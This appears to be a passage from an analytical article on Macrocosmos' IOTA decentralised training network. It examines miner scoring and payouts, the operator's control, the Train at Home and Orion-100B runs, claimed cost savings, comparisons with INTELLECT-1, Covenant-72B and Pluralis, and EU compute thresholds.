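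This is closer to what Dolatabadi and colleagues propose, and it should let validators check more miners. But comparing miners with their peers again requires most of them to be honest. The scores also ignore backward passes, which were the basis for pay in 2025. Miners can't skip backward passes, because each miner can have only a limited number of batches in progress before it has to wait for gradients. But Macrocosmos doesn't explain how validators would detect a miner that returned false gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard both false gradients and false activations as serious threats.

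Each miner's weight on the blockchain, which determines its share of emissions, is

weight = (S / ΣS) · (1 − b) · w · a

S is the miner's score and ΣS is the total for all miners in the run. The burn factor b is the fraction of the run's rewards that Macrocosmos withholds, w is the run's share of the subnet's emissions, and a is the fraction of the period during which the run was active. For example, a miner might have 300 of the 10,000 points in a run that has 60% of emissions, was active half the time and has a burn factor of 20%. The miner's weight is then 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0072, or 0.72%. The run's miners have a combined weight of 24%.

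Macrocosmos burns whatever the miners don't earn. It describes this as sending the tokens to the subnet owner, but Bittensor destroys miner rewards assigned to the owner's key. The total that miners can receive is also capped. If a configuration error allocates more than 100% of emissions to the runs, nobody gets paid for that period and all the emissions are burned.

Miners who put in equal effort can earn different amounts, because stages differ in how many miners they have and how much forward work they do. If 1,000 batches pass through a stage with five miners, each miner processes 200 on average. With ten miners, the average is 100.

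Each run has its own policy for removing miners with low scores. Macrocosmos can set it to remove nobody, to remove a fixed number of the lowest scorers after every epoch, or to remove everyone at or below a certain score. Removing a fixed number can push out good miners when the whole stage is strong. New miners are exempt while they download the weights, and the orchestrator skips any round of removals that would leave a stage unable to function. A miner that crashes can restart and rejoin the same stage, but the wait between repeated attempts grows to about five minutes.

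Train at Home, the company's app for contributing a Mac's spare computing power, checks whether each device is running the correct software, according to TAO Daily's *Training at Home Launch*. Payouts normally arrive about once a day, but Macrocosmos' *TAH Support and FAQs* says the company freezes them if the model's loss hasn't reached a new low during the period. It may pay the frozen amounts later, subject to conditions it hasn't yet set. The freeze limits what Macrocosmos spends on a failing run, but it also withholds pay from honest participants because of other people's sabotage or an ordinary bad day in training. Quinque and colleagues had promised fixed pay for each activation processed.

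### How much the operator decides

Macrocosmos' current overview, *Subnet 9 IOTA*, still describes IOTA as a "permissionless" system designed for "trustless environments". "Permissionless" is a fair description of joining, since Train at Home doesn't require an account and people need a wallet only if they want to be paid. But Macrocosmos can remove any miner at any time, whatever its score. It can also ban an owner, which removes all of that owner's miners at once and blocks any waiting to join. The company keeps a record of every removal.

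"Trustless" is harder to defend. The term fits if it only means that participants may be strangers or cheats, since miners don't have to trust each other much. But Macrocosmos has also called IOTA itself a "trustless pretraining protocol", and miners have to trust the company a great deal because it can apply a multiplier to any miner's score. If it doubled the score of the miner in the example above, that miner's weight would rise from 0.72% to about 1.40%, and everyone else in the run would lose nearly 3% of their pay.

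The validators provided little independent protection under the 2025 arrangement. Bittensor normally guards against a rogue validator by trimming outlying scores. But IOTA's orchestrator pooled the validators' results, and every validator then submitted the same pooled scores to the blockchain. Macrocosmos presented this agreement as an advantage, but it also meant that comparing the validators' scores wouldn't reveal an error in the pooled ones.

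Quinque and colleagues chose the hub deliberately, for the oversight it gave. They may well have been right, because this kind of training is hard to check. Even the alternative from Dolatabadi and colleagues needs trusted verifiers and assumes that honest miners run the first and last stages.

Macrocosmos publishes some of its decisions through its *Auditor Payout System*, where anyone can look up why the company bought a particular GPU for a run, what it paid and which alternatives it rejected. The records exist only for runs created with auditing switched on, and they cover purchases, not scores, multipliers or bans. They also show that Macrocosmos selects and pays for some of the machines in IOTA runs, so not all of the computing power comes from independent participants.

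Miners chose how to train in the old competition, but they no longer do in IOTA. They came closest to influencing its design in the routing contest on Subnet 1. According to Macrocosmos' *Ended*, entrants wrote algorithms to route batches and rebalance the stages in a simulated network of 96 unreliable machines, and the fastest algorithm won. The contest covered only where the data goes. An IOTA miner that invented a better optimiser would have no reason to use it, because its activations might stop matching its peers', which would lower its score.

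## What the training runs show about scale and cost

IOTA went live on 2 June 2025, according to Macrocosmos' *News and updates*, about two months after work on it began. The goal was to train a model with 15 billion parameters, split into five stages, and anyone could join. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because it was overloaded and participants were attacking it.

In July, the company dropped down to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, split into three stages, which it could train quickly and often. Between August 2025 and April 2026 it ran over 700 experiments on this model and processed almost 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so these experiments used roughly 1.35 × 10²³ operations, about 200 times as many as Orion-100B used later. Cruz wanted to find out what broke rather than produce a useful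 model.

Cruz says IOTA became about ten times faster over this period. Partway through, in November 2025, Squires gave much larger figures. He told Kassab in *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos* that IOTA had become 20 times faster in a month and would become another 15 times faster within two weeks, for a total of 300 times. The founders may have measured different things, but Cruz's figure is safer because he gave it afterwards.

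### Train at Home

Macrocosmos unveiled its Mac app later that November and opened it to everyone on 10 February 2026, according to a company post listed on Reletter. People downloaded it 2,500 times in the first two weeks, and about 500 machines were active, according to The TAO Daily's *Training AI Without Data Centres*, a summary of an interview with Cruz.

The TAO Daily's *How IOTA is Turning People's MacBooks Into a Global AI Training Swarm* reports on one run in which 815 participants trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 4.5 billion tokens over 13 days. The lowest loss was 4.719. Keeping a single model training that long on hundreds of strangers' computers is an achievement, but the model was poor, with a perplexity of about 112 at that loss.

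The network was also slow, processing about 4,000 tokens per second. In the ResBM speed test, eight modest data-centre chips on 80 Mbps links processed around 7,000 tokens per second with a model of similar size, and reached losses of about 4 after training on a fourteenth as much text. Losses on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but this gap is probably too wide to be due to the difference in datasets.

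New participants were part of the problem because their optimisers took time to align with those of others on the same stage, and until then their updates added noise. The next version of the software let participants share their optimiser states, which required uploading large files. Cruz acknowledged in June that Train at Home still needed work to reach "acceptable speed and machine learning outcomes".

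A more ambitious run began on 3 June 2026. Const, who had also rebuilt Subnet 3, set it up in five minutes for about 5 TAO, according to The TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*. The run used 128 machines to train a model with 3 billion parameters in seven stages, with a target of 50 billion tokens. That is close to the 60 billion tokens given by the usual rule of 20 per parameter, so the model would be worth benchmarking if the run finished. The article was published just after the run began and has no results.

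### Orion-100B

Cruz reported a far larger model the same month, Orion-100B, trained on very different machines. It has 100 billion parameters in 90 transformer blocks and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3.2. Macrocosmos split it into 16 stages and ran three replicas, using 48 machines with one 80-gigabyte A100 each. It rented the machines from several providers in five data centres, all in the United States, although Cruz describes the infrastructure as "globally distributed".

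The median machine could upload at 856 Mbps and download at 1,322 Mbps, over ten times the speed of the links in the ResBM test. ResBM compressed the activations by 64x, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At the median upload speed, this shortens each transfer from about 1.3 seconds to 0.02. Even an 80 Mbps link would need only about 0.2 seconds to send the compressed activations, so these transfers alone wouldn't rule out home connections.

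The machines trained for 100 minutes at a time on average and then spent 22 minutes uploading and merging their weights, so training took up about 82% of the time. Cruz calculates that merging after every 100 updates instead of every 10 would raise this to 98%. A few slow connections delayed the merges but did not stop the run.

During the training phases, the chips averaged an MFU of 30.8%, the share of their peak arithmetic speed that went into training the model. MFU reached 38% in the best six hours, when no machines dropped out. Cruz equates these figures with about 65% and 82% of the speed of the same chips on fast local connections, which implies a local MFU of about 47%. The 65% excludes the merges, and with them included, Orion ran at about 53% of the local speed.

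The 65% measures only speed, though The TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos Makes the Case for Liquid Training Over Bigger GPU Clusters* misreads it as performance "at the model quality level". Cruz reports that the loss fell steadily and that the three replicas stayed consistent with each other. He gives no benchmark scores, but a model this early in training would do badly on benchmarks anyway.

### How far the run got

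Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At Cruz's price of $1.25 per machine-hour, renting the 48 machines for that long would have cost only about $3,000.

By the 20-token rule, a model the size of Orion-100B needs 2 trillion training tokens. Orion-100B was trained on 0.055% of that. The same machines would need seven years to process the rest at the 9,000 tokens per second that Cruz reports for the training phases, even if they never paused to merge.

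The speed of 9,000 tokens per second is probably too high to be the run's average. At that speed, the 28 cycles that Cruz plots would have produced 1.5 billion tokens, more than the reported total. The reported MFU implies about 7,700 tokens per second, and the reported token total implies about 6,500. Including the time spent on merges, the run averaged about 5,300 tokens per second. At that rate, training on 2 trillion tokens would take almost 12 years.

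More machines would shorten this. To finish in three months at the more generous speed, IOTA would need about 28 times as many, or 84 replicas instead of three. But training becomes less efficient as more workers train separately between merges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites tests of DiLoCo in which going from one worker to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 84 replicas gives a factor of about 2.4, which would turn three months into seven. This is a rough extrapolation, and IOTA's random routes could make the loss larger or smaller. Orion-100B used only three replicas, so it provides little evidence about the loss at this scale.

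### Is it cheaper?

Cruz compares the cost of a single copy of each model. The 16 A100s in an Orion replica cost $20 an hour, while a Covenant-72B participant's eight B200s cost $50. The TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* concludes that Orion beat Covenant-72B "on both scale and economics".

The comparison is fair for the cost of entry and even understates IOTA's advantage, since one participant can join with a single A100 at $1.25 an hour. It doesn't show that IOTA's training is cheaper, because the B200s are much faster. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second and the B200 at about 2,250 trillion, at the two-byte precision common in training.

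| | 16 A100s | 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $20 | $50 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 4,992 | 18,000 |
| Peak speed per dollar of hourly price | 250 | 360 |

At Cruz's prices, the B200s offer 44% more peak speed for the money. Training never reaches peak speed, but the B200s would match the value of Orion's A100s even at an MFU of 21%.

Macrocosmos later made a bolder claim in *The Case for Liquid Training*, saying that IOTA trained 100-billion-parameter models "at 30% of the cost by using heterogeneous, non-frontier, available hardware". Later coverage seems to have taken its 30% figure from this essay. The essay gives no calculation and refers readers to Cruz's report, where the nearest figure is 40%, from the comparison of $20 with $50. The hardware wasn't heterogeneous either, because every machine had the same kind of chip.

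The claim is hard to reconcile with Cruz's numbers. If the distributed A100s run at 65% of the speed of local ones, they save money only when they rent for less than 65% of the price. At $1.25 an hour, they would be cheaper than a conventional cluster only if its A100s rented for more than about $1.92 an hour. For the total cost to be 30% of the conventional cost, the cluster's A100s would have to rent for about $6.40 an hour, more than the $6.25 that Cruz's figures imply for a B200.

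The 30% figure derived in the essay is the saving from keeping GPUs busy for more of the time. If the owner of a fleet of GPUs raises its productive use from 60% to 85% of the time, the fixed cost per useful hour falls by about 30%. Macrocosmos presents this calculation only as an illustration, and the other claim amounts to a much larger saving of 70%.

This illustration is part of a more promising argument, which Macrocosmos calls liquid training. Companies that run AI models for users need enough chips for the busiest hours, so many chips sit idle at other times. Training could use those chips until demand returns. Running an otherwise idle chip costs its owner little beyond electricity, so the owner could rent it out very cheaply and still earn more than by leaving it idle. Cloud providers already rent out interruptible machines at discounts of up to 90%, according to Cruz.

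Orion-100B didn't test mixed hardware, interruptible machines, untrusted participants or consumer devices, which Cruz lists as the next steps. Macrocosmos chose the machines for the run partly for their reliability. Squires had told Kassab that decentralised training can't be economically competitive without permissionless scaling. By that standard, a run on 48 machines that the company rented itself can't show whether decentralised training is competitive on cost.

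By November 2026, Macrocosmos was using software to choose the GPUs it buys for IOTA runs. The software ranks offers by price, memory and number of chips per machine, and it can handle interruptible machines. The prices Macrocosmos publishes for audited runs could eventually provide the cost evidence that Orion-100B lacks.

Macrocosmos said it would bring IOTA to pilot customers in the second half of 2026, and Cruz gave a target price of 10% to 20% of the cost of centralised training. By November, the company was offering a software kit and a managed service on its product page, *The home of liquid training*. The page lists no customers or new training runs.

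### How it compares with other distributed runs

Cruz believes Orion-100B is the largest pretraining run yet on machines connected over the open internet. This is plausible if measured by model size, but other runs did far more training.

| Run | Parameters | Each site or participant held | Who supplied the machines | Tokens | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | The whole model | Outside contributors | 1 trillion | Yes |
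| Covenant-72B | 72B | The whole model | Anyone with eight B200s | About 1.1 trillion | Yes |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 107B | Part of the model | The researchers | Undisclosed | No |
| Orion-100B | 100B | One of 16 stages | Macrocosmos, by renting | 1.1 billion | No |

Covenant-72B, whose developers report the token count above, was trained with about 700 times as much computing as Orion-100B. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was trained with about 90 times as much as Orion-100B. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of computing. Training over the internet therefore doesn't seem to have reduced INTELLECT-1's quality much. IOTA has no comparable result at any size.

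Researchers at China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs partially trained DiLoCoX-107B a year before Orion, which undercuts Cruz's statement that Orion was "significantly bigger than anyone had ever tried before". Jack Clark says in *Import AI 418* that they used 20 machines with eight Nvidia A800 chips each, on a network artificially limited to 1 Gbps. The loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 with ordinary synchronisation. Orion-100B was a more realistic test because its data crossed the internet, but Cruz didn't publish a comparison of losses at full size, as the DiLoCoX researchers did.

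Pluralis Research, which also splits its models into stages, did a training run under the hardest conditions. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes how the company trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on over 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. The public could join, some connections were as slow as 80 Mbps, and some GPUs took about five times as long as others to process a batch.

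In Pluralis's run, machines dropped out so often that merges regularly failed, and some participants averaged their updates with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let training continue anyway and periodically averaged a small part of the weights to stop the copies drifting too far apart. It also found that slow newcomers held back the whole network, because the routing software inherited from SWARM gave them work first. IOTA will probably have similar problems when it takes Orion beyond identical rented chips. IOTA's model was 13 times larger than Pluralis's, but Pluralis has already tried most of what Cruz lists as next steps.

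### How far training over the internet could go

Epoch AI's December 2025 assessment of decentralised training is the most thorough by an outsider, though it doesn't cover IOTA. It concludes that training over the internet on the scale of the largest models is technically feasible. Existing methods for reducing traffic would allow much larger runs, and the bigger obstacle is gathering enough chips. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones. That amount was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for conventional runs, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade.

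Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. Orion-100B reached about 5 × 10¹⁵, even at its reported 9,000 tokens per second. IOTA's computing rate would have to grow more than 150-fold to match that network.

This possible growth matters for regulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres are an attractive point of control for governments because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls distributed training one of the most significant "political technologies" in AI research because it could let federations of smaller organisations train frontier models together. But he suspects centralised training will always be better because it has less communication overhead.

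Orion-100B used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, far too few to trigger any rule based on computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, about 15,000 times as many. Training on the full 2 trillion tokens would still have used only about an eighth of that amount. To reach the threshold in a year at Orion's efficiency, IOTA would need about 4,000 A100s, at a cost of roughly $44 million. A company with that much money could rent an ordinary cluster instead. Regulators would have more difficulty with thousands of independent owners pooling their machines. IOTA's largest reported run of that kind had 815 participants and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters.
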